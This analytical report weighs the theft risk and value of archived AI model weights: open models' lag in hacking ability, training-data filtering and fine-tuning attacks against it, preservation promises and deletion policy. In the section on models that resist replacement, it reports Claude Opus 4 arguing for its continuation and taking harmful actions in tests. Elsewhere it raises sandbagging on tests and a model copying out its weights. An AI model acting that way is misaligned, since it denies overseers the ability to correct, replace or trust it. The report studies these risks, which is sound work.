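For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights were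 released on November 4.

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model toward public tests, deliberately or by accident, and the targets a thief would use a stolen model against will not be on those tests. A developer that wants to protect an old model less because an open one has overtaken it should rely on private tests for that comparison.

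Even ten months is short compared with the service life of a commercial model. The table compares five retired or soon-to-be-retired models with open models that scored higher on Epoch AI's index.

| Closed model | Score | Open-weight model | Score | Release of the open model | Closed model's end of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 126.0 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 142.2 | May 28, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
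| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | July 25, 2025 | February 19, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | July 25, 2025 | June 15, 2026 |
| o3 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | January 27, 2026 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | April 20, 2026 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) |

In every case the open model appeared more than six months before the closed model's last day. Except in the comparison with GPT-4, the differences are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4 a range of 140 to 150 and Qwen3 a range of 142 to 153. But stronger open models have been released since, so it is probably true that by the time a company archives a model, one at least as capable overall is usually free to download.

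### Strong overall, weak at hacking

An index of general capability averages many tests, while an attacker needs only some of the abilities it covers. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's flagship of summer 2026, was just 95 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when its weights were released. British and American government testers had examined its hacking ability shortly before the release. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

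An old closed model could therefore score lower than an open one on general tests and still be better at breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such differences in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model for hacking at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

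Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did even worse at the longer attack. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that Anthropic later scheduled for retirement. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had been the only open model, stealing Sonnet 4.5 would have helped an attacker carry out long operations. But GLM-5.2 was also available to download, so stealing Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't have helped. O in the formula is the best open model for the specific task, which may not be the highest-ranked model overall.

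AISI estimated that, overall, open models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It did not try hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months for October 2026. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. If they are roughly right, open models take somewhat longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, but still less time than most closed models spend in service.

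Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the open model's training data to limit its hacking ability. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model that anyone can now download is still far better at hacking than the one before it.

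*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports AISI's later tests of the released model on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defenses than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, and neither completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5, a lag within AISI's July estimate. A thief who held a stored model from early 2026 would probably gain little hacking ability from it today, despite Moonshot AI's precautions.

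### Can someone put the missing knowledge back?

How long a deliberate weakness lasts depends on how the developer created it. Many methods train a finished model to suppress or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the suppression. Leaving the material out of the original training text works much better, because there is no suppressed knowledge to recover.

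O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know nothing about certain topics in biology that matter for biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 documents on these topics. Any training document that contained fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks. Over 90% of the documents did.
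2. A small model trained to recognize dangerous biology read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the main training text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

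O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models as a malicious user might, fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material, whereas earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

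However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 0.06% as much text as the original training. A determined attacker could use far more computing time and text. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The experiment shows that filtering makes a gap hard to close, but not how hard it would be for a government or a well-funded group.

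O'Brien and colleagues also got around the filter by putting a passage containing the answer into the prompt, which the filtered models used well. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

An archived model from before developers began filtering training data may contain information that a much stronger open model never learned. A thief could use both, getting the missing facts from the old model and having the new one reason with them. The formula max(S, O) − O would then understate what the theft adds, because it treats the models as alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues did not test such a pair, but they point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly without any model. So the old model would add most where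 it had learned something that is hard to look up.

Filtering probably doesn't leave such a gap in hacking ability. Moonshot AI probably didn't filter training data the way *Deep Ignorance* did, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Removing material from post-training can't erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work and also useful for attacks. A developer therefore can't leave out code the way it can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, which few of its customers need.

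A gap in open models' knowledge of biology would last only if every strong open model had it, because attackers can choose the least filtered one and keep their copy regardless of later releases. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. To find out whether its archived model could still give attackers help with biology that open models can't, a company would have to fine-tune the strongest open models and test them itself.

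### When does an open model overtake a stored one?

Suppose a stored model leads the best open model by a factor of 16 in effective compute, which includes the gains from later enhancements. Suppose also that open models gain a factor of 4 each year, which is what Ord's rate of decline implies for a developer with constant training spending, and that the stored model gains a factor of 1.5 each year from better tools and fine-tuning. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1.5 is little more than a guess.

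After t years the stored model stands at 16 × 1.5ᵗ and the best open model at 4ᵗ. The open model catches up when the two are equal:

t = log 16 ÷ log (4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.8 years

Without enhancements, the stored model's lead would last log 16 ÷ log 4 = 2 years. The enhancements extend it by about ten months.

| Years in the archive | Stored model | Best open model | Stored model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
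| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 6 times |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 2.3 times |
| 2.8 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 3 | 54 | 64 | behind |
| 4 | 81 | 256 | far behind |

The stored model's exploitable capability rises throughout, to about five times its starting level after four years. If marginal risk tracks the model's lead over downloadable models, that risk falls throughout and reaches zero before the end of the third year. The assumed 16-fold starting lead is generous and would be more typical of a model with an unusual strength in one field. At these rates, it equals a lag of two years, whereas a lag of three to seven months equals a lead of only about 1.4 to 2.2 times. At the same rates, downloadable models with a seven-month lag would take about ten months to catch up if the stored model were enhanced.

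The lead is an imperfect guide to risk because some attacks become possible only at a certain level of capability. If an attack needs a model at level 30, stealing the stored model doesn't help at first, because neither model can carry out the attack. The stored model reaches level 30 after about 1.6 years and the open one after about 2.5. For the roughly eleven months in between, the theft would give an attacker a capability unavailable elsewhere. The table shows how this window depends on the level the attack requires.

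| Level the attack requires | Stored model reaches it | Open model reaches it | When the theft adds this danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Already there | 1.7 years | From the start until 1.7 years |
| 30 | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | For about eleven months |
| 60 | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | Never |

The open model reaches the required level first whenever that level is above 50, where the two models meet. If the level is below 50, a developer that watched only the shrinking lead could lower its protection shortly before the theft became most dangerous. It would have to work out which model will acquire each dangerous ability first. Open models also improve in jumps, when someone releases a new one, so a window could close suddenly or stay open for months longer than it would if they improved smoothly.

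### If the supply of open models slows down

The result depends heavily on how fast open models improve. If they improved by a factor of 3 a year, the stored model's lead would last 4 years instead of 2.8. At a factor of 2, it would last 9.6 years. If companies stopped publishing weights, people could still improve the existing open models with new tools and fine-tuning. If those improvements matched the stored model's factor of 1.5 a year, the lead would stay at 16 indefinitely. Exploitable capability would keep rising, and marginal risk would no longer fall.

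Companies can stop releasing weights at any time, and they decide model by model. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the company's API, although Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller Qwen3 model two months earlier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, because developers need revenue to pay for further investment. Governments could also restrict releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a major American developer resumed releasing them.

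If Chinese companies alone stopped releasing open models, the effect would be moderate at first. Amazon Ergo would become the strongest new open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's figures. The longer-term effect would depend on whether American companies kept releasing open models near the frontier without Chinese competition, which is hard to predict.

A shortage of chips could slow the Chinese developers even if they wanted to continue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. So far this has not kept Chinese open models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. But Moonshot AI attributes the improvements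 in Kimi K3.1 Pro to substantially more computing in post-training. If progress in open models now depends on large amounts of post-training compute, limited access to chips should matter more than it has so far.

If open releases stopped, people who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have them, so weaker old models like GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 would not regain their value. The exceptions would be old models with a strength that the last open ones lacked, perhaps because of filtering. The main concern would be the closed models that were ahead when the releases stopped. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, scored 368 on Raschka's index on December 3, 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If no stronger open model followed, Fable 5.2 could enter the archive in a year or two still ahead of the open models, and Anthropic could not count on its theft becoming less harmful over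 time.

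## Why keep old weights at all?

Deleting every copy of a model removes the risk that someone will steal it, so a developer needs a reason to keep one. Storage is cheap. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, gives estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but the figure is plausible for disk space alone. The bigger concerns are the expense of guarding the copy and the harm that would follow if someone stole it. Whether the weights are worth keeping despite these concerns depends on who needs them and for how long.

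### Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on. This matters for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. The commitment doesn't mention base models, other training checkpoints or versions that customers fine-tuned.

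Anthropic listed four costs of retiring models:

- Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have a lot to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

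All four downsides come from taking a model out of service. Storing the weights doesn't undo any of them; it only allows Anthropic to bring the model back later. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but assumed that the company was keeping its weights anyway. He also noted that the promise would last only as long as the company, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic failed.

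Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them. Staff ask a model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and keep the transcripts along with the weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on the answers. It first tried the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but it asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for such users, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

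### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, and in February announced two special measures in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Under the first, paying subscribers can still use Opus 3 on Claude's website, and developers can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic kept the model available because many users and researchers were fond of it.

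The second measure came from the interviews, in which Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post each essay but don't edit it. Anthropic acknowledged that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

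Retirement changed little about the security of Opus 3, because working copies remain in service outside the archive.

Anthropic did not promise the same treatment for other models. By December 2026 it had retired seven more, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had set January 22, 2027 as the date for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's deprecation page lists no continued access for any of the seven, but it doesn't list Opus 3's either, so this is only weak evidence that they are unavailable. Anthropic still hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date.

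In January 2026, Anthropic repeated its promise to keep the weights, The Decoder reported. The promise appears in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

No other large developer appears to have made a comparable promise, and Mowshowitz knew of none in November 2025. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). Notice helps customers prepare, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping the weights. Companies that release open-weight models don't need to promise preservation, because many other people hold copies. Open release is probably the most durable way to preserve a model, but the developer can never reverse it.

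### Comparing generations of models

A researcher who invents a new safety test in 2028 can run it on a model from 2024 only if someone still has the weights. The model's saved answers are no substitute, because they don't cover the new test's questions.

The research group Anima Labs could find a trend in Claude models' attitudes to retirement only because it still had access to several generations of them. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) describes 630 interviews that the group conducted with 14 Claude models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written on the group's behalf, reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are significantly less so.

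Interviews like these need only the model's answers, which a developer can provide through an API without handing over the weights. To study what happens inside a model, researchers also have to read the numbers it computes between question and answer. In both cases the developer must keep the exact weights, because a new model trained to imitate the old one might copy its style without the flaw that a researcher wants to study.

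This need has no natural end date. One or two models from each generation would probably be enough for many comparisons, but it is hard to predict which ones will be interesting. Tessera and Janus also argue that companies are poorly placed to do this research themselves, since they have little incentive to pursue questions that could hurt them. If they are right, an archive is less useful to safety research when only its owner can use it.

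### Repeating published experiments

Scientists can no longer repeat many experiments that used commercial models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of those papers relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies had been shut down.

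*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of a model in research abstracts. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Publishing takes so long that a third of the papers using Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

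*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study whose measurements ended on June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of its fifteen models were no longer available. Other researchers can still check the analysis because the raw outputs survive, but they can't run the experiment again.

Keeping the weights would solve only part of this problem. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 14% of the mentions of closed models specify the exact version, so in many cases nobody could tell which archived file to load. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that a faithful repetition also needs the original prompts and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Anthropic's October 2026 API rejects that setting, so the company would also have to preserve some of its old software.

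A developer could meet most of this need by keeping the exact versions it released and running them on request for perhaps ten years. It wouldn't have to keep base models or intermediate checkpoints that outside researchers never used. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models rather than closed ones for work that must stay repeatable, such as clinical guidelines and submissions to regulators, and archiving the weights alongside the paper. That doesn't help researchers who study the closed model itself.

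### Incidents and lawsuits

When an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the logs can show each step it took, but not what triggered the deletion or how likely it is to happen again. Investigators who have the weights can study both questions by recreating the situation hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time. If the agent never deletes the database in 300 attempts under the original conditions, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no deletions (0.99³⁰⁰). Testing a newer model instead wouldn't settle either question, since it may behave differently.

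Investigating incidents that involve AI models is already part of safety work. Anthropic's research page *Alignment* lists two investigations from 2026, one into cybersecurity incidents and one into unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use. Most investigations probably begin while the model is still in service. Archived weights matter for incidents discovered after the model is retired, and they are useful only if the developer has also kept the logs, prompts and scaffold.

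Courts and regulators could use the same kind of test. Someone who sues over a chatbot's harmful answer can rely mainly on the saved conversation, but an expert witness might need to run the model to show whether the answer was rare or typical, and whether a simple safeguard would have prevented it. For this purpose, the developer needs to keep only the version in dispute, until the case is over or the deadline for suing has passed. A company that expects to lose may prefer to delete the model, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

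### Users who want a model back

OpenAI gave users no notice before it first withdrew GPT-4o, and TIME's *When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies* reported a widespread backlash before the model's return. When OpenAI announced the second withdrawal in January 2026, it said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, so that share could mean several hundred thousand people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* calls the figure skewed, because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and free users had no access to GPT-4o.

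These users need a working model, so storing the weights doesn't help them by itself. A good successor may satisfy some of them. OpenAI used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users controls for traits such as warmth.

The petition asks OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights under a noncommercial research license. That would let people run the model for as long as they liked, but criminals would ignore the license. Even some advocates of preservation are wary of publishing weights. Mowshowitz quotes Janus, who thinks companies may reasonably protect their trade secrets and asks whether people would want their own brains "open sourced". Limited access, like that Anthropic arranged for Opus 3, meets the users' need with less risk, and the developer can end it when few people still use the model.

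### Models that resist replacement

Anthropic's first reason for the promise is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. A model that can expect its weights to survive may have less reason to resist replacement. Mowshowitz adds that future models will know how companies treated earlier ones and will form expectations from it, so the promise could affect them too.

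For this to work, a model has to know about the promise, believe it and care about its weights in particular. The last condition is doubtful. *Model weight preservation* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed sadness about conversations ending. Storing the weights doesn't keep conversations from ending.

It is also hard to find out what a model prefers. Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes thought Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers in its interview with Anthropic were untypical, and suspected that Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz doubts that these people's own conversations showed a more real version of the model than the interview did, since both settings influence the answers.

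Starlight suspects that newer models object less to retirement because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. A simpler explanation is training, since Anthropic says that teaching models to respond more positively to such situations is part of its approach. If training removes the aversion, this reason for keeping weights is weaker for newer models. If it only teaches them not to express it, as Tessera and Janus fear, the danger remains and is harder to detect.

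This argument requires a developer to keep its word indefinitely. Deleting even a model nobody needs could teach later models that the company breaks its promises. But an absolute promise may not be believable. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a company shouldn't bind itself to keep a model that proves extremely dangerous, and *Model weight preservation* argues that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible.

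### Does storage help the models themselves?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Claude's moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for its own sake, as "deeply uncertain". The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights for other reasons.

*Model weight preservation* takes welfare seriously and still doubts that storage does much for it. The answer depends on what the moral patient would be:

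- **The model as an abstract pattern.** One stored copy keeps the pattern in existence, but this may be like preserving a person's DNA. If someone used your DNA after your death to create people who lived happily, you would still be dead, and their happiness wouldn't make up for anything you had suffered.
- **A copy running on a particular machine.** A developer would have to keep every machine that ran the model. The chatbots put the cost at six to eight orders of magnitude more than storing one copy, which would be up to about $100 million a year at the low end and $10 billion at the high end.
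- **A single conversation.** Several machines may handle different parts of one conversation. Keeping the weights on some other machine probably doesn't preserve it.
- **A line of copies, each made from an earlier one.** Here storage could help, because every copy descends from the first. But many branches would still end without a surviving descendant.

An obvious weakness of the DNA comparison is that weights contain most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't contain a person's. The post responds with the example of a double of you in a distant galaxy, with the same genes and mind. If you died, you wouldn't survive just because your double did. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks similarity alone is enough for survival, but your double has no causal connection to you, while a copy of the weights comes directly from the original. That causal link makes the fourth possibility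 the most promising one for preservation. The post's argument makes it less likely that storage benefits a model but doesn't rule it out.

Storage might also satisfy a model's preferences, if the model has any that matter morally. But in conversations with the post's author, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. The post recommends that developers ask models about this in retirement interviews, after explaining the main views of survival. According to the post, most of the benefit of Anthropic's promise will probably come from the precedent, which could make more effective measures easier to adopt later.

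If the welfare argument holds at all, a developer would need to keep the full weights, possibly for decades, until people understood these questions much better and could act on what they had learned.

### Stored weights that nobody can use

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available to the public, even if access is expensive and slower. He sees two main costs. Engineers have to keep an old model compatible with systems that keep changing. The company must also either keep machines idle between occasional requests or make users wait while it loads the model. He admits he doesn't know these costs even to within an order of magnitude, but he expects them to be worth paying for the sake of research and goodwill.

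Tessera and Janus object to retirement itself. They argue that an archive keeps the model but not the working relationships and communities that formed around it, and that these may not recover if the model returns years later. They also point out that being able to bring a model back doesn't mean anyone will.

This criticism is convincing for users and outside researchers, who gain nothing from weights they can't reach. It applies less to incident investigations and lawsuits, where the developer can load the model when needed. Access also creates a security risk, because it puts working copies outside the archive. Loading a model for a few days at a time would limit that risk and still allow many experiments.

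### The value of deciding later

Anthropic describes its promise to keep old weights as a way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". A developer that keeps the weights can still delete them later, but it can't undo a deletion. Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by postponing an irreversible decision until they know more.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a need for the weights will emerge within a year, making them worth 10 units to the developer. If no need emerges, they are useless, and guarding them permanently would cost 5 units, including the risk of theft. Keeping them for the first year costs 1 unit either way. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the choices compare.

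| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | None | 0 |
| Keep permanently, whatever happens | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 | −3 |
| Keep for a year, then decide | 0.2 × 10 − 1 | +1 |

Keeping the weights is worthwhile here only because the developer can still delete them later, and a promise never to delete them removes that advantage. Under its promise, Anthropic can still revive a model but is less free to delete it. That may be reasonable if the aim is to earn the trust of future models. It makes less sense for reproducing experiments or preparing for lawsuits, where a developer could set a review date and delete the weights once they were no longer needed.

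The option to revive a model lasts only as long as its archive. If the file becomes unreadable or the company fails without a successor, nobody can revive the model, and outsiders may not know that it is lost. A higher risk of theft also makes it less worthwhile to keep the weights and decide later.

In the example, suppose the first year's cost of 1 unit is made up of 0.2 for guarding the weights and 0.8 in expected harm from theft, based on a 2% chance of a theft that would do 40 units of harm. If the chance of theft rises to 5%, the year's cost rises to 2.2 units, and waiting has an expected value of −0.2. The developer should then delete the weights immediately, unless it can protect them better at a reasonable cost.

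## When should weights be deleted, and can deletion be trusted?

Anthropic once had a written rule that it would delete weights it could not protect well enough. The rule was in section 6.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary plan for preventing its models from causing catastrophes, which took effect in May 2025. Six months later, Anthropic promised to preserve its released models for as long as the company exists, with no exception for models it could not protect.

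### The two promises

Version 2.2 based its security requirements on what a model could do. Every model needed at least AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the basic standard. A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3. Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, but it did not have to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. These requirements applied to stored models as well as those offered to customers, so they covered the archive.

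Section 6.2 dealt with a model that needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could provide it. The company would take two steps:

1. It would look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance but was quicker to set up, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network with no other purpose. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had to approve the measure and share their plan with the board.
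2. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the weights.

Under the matching rule for customers' access, Anthropic would withdraw the model, which was easier to undo because the company could bring it back once its safeguards were ready.

Anthropic expected to need such restrictions only rarely. It was probably right about deletion, because a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford an isolated network to store it on. The rule also covered only ASL-3. Anthropic expected to have to protect models against states if they could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI development. Section 6.2 did not commit the company to deleting those models if it failed to protect them against states, although they would be the hardest to guard.

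The deletion rule and the preservation promise were both in force for sixteen weeks. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that has no deletion rule. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because one developer can't keep the overall risk low by itself, since if a careful company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The rewrite also dropped a firm commitment that the research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which was to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

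Anthropic released four more versions by July 2026. Neither the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) nor the change summaries on Anthropic's website contain an entry about removing or restoring the deletion rule. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. In that version, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, but it gives no plan for weights it can't protect.

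These documents don't connect the rule's disappearance to the preservation promise. Even so, Anthropic would now break a promise by deleting a released model, whereas in 2025 it could have cited a rule that required deletion. Anthropic could always have broken either commitment. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity notes that the company could always revise its policy and had said so in the text.

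### A model too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström accepts that Anthropic has considerable reasons for keeping old models, but he objects in the case of a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous after its release. He finds this case plausible because he considers companies' pre-release tests unreliable. A capable model might deliberately do badly on them, and since GPT-4 people have often discovered new abilities in models months after release.

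If Anthropic discovered that a model already in service could help build biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or improve itself, it would have to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or that model or a related one could copy them out of the company's systems. Häggström argues that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless, and Anthropic should then break its promise to keep them. He adds that if such a situation is plausible, Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

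One of Häggström's readers replied that the company could move the weights to a maximum-security facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there for a time, and set a date for permanent deletion. Taking the weights offline would help a great deal, because a model that isn't running can't copy itself. Nobody could steal the weights over the internet either, though insiders or burglars could still take them.

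The best reason to keep a model with a dangerous ability is that researchers could learn how the ability arose and whether newer models share it. But they would have to run the model to study most of its behavior, so people and machines would repeatedly handle usable weights. The longer the research continued, the less the facility would function as sealed storage.

A deletion date limits the risk of keeping weights only if the developer keeps to it. The World Health Assembly planned to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus in 1999, but repeatedly postponed the date so that research could continue. A developer could make postponement harder by setting a rule that the weights will be deleted on the chosen date unless a named group decides, with written reasons, to keep them longer.

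Häggström's case is strongest for a model that would remain unusually dangerous for a long time. Open models have recently caught up in hacking within about four to seven months, so a year or two of offline storage would probably outlast the danger from a model that was unusual only in its hacking ability. Ability in biology could stay rare much longer if open-model developers filter their training data. Deletion also does little good if the developer has a newer model with the same ability on its servers, because a thief would take that one.

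An exception for dangerous models would make a promise to keep weights less reassuring to models that might resist replacement. The capable models that a company most wants to reassure are also the ones it might have to delete. Häggström rejects reassurance as a reason for preservation. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model, it should never have developed and deployed that model. This is a fair criticism of the decision to develop and deploy the model, but it doesn't settle what to do with a model that already exists. A promise to keep the weights unless no available storage is safe enough would have met most of his objection, and Anthropic's section 6.2 already contained such a condition.

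### How to destroy a file

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until other data replace them, and recovery software can often read them in the meantime.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a widely used guide to doing this properly. The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced one from 2014. Sanitization means making it infeasible to recover the data with a given level of effort, and stronger methods hold up against more effort. The compliance website Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes the guide's three methods:

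| Method | What the owner does | What it should defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage that users can reach | Casual attempts at recovery |
| Purge | Uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks of memory or destroying the encryption key | Sophisticated laboratory attacks |
| Destroy | Shreds or burns the drive | Any attempt at recovery |

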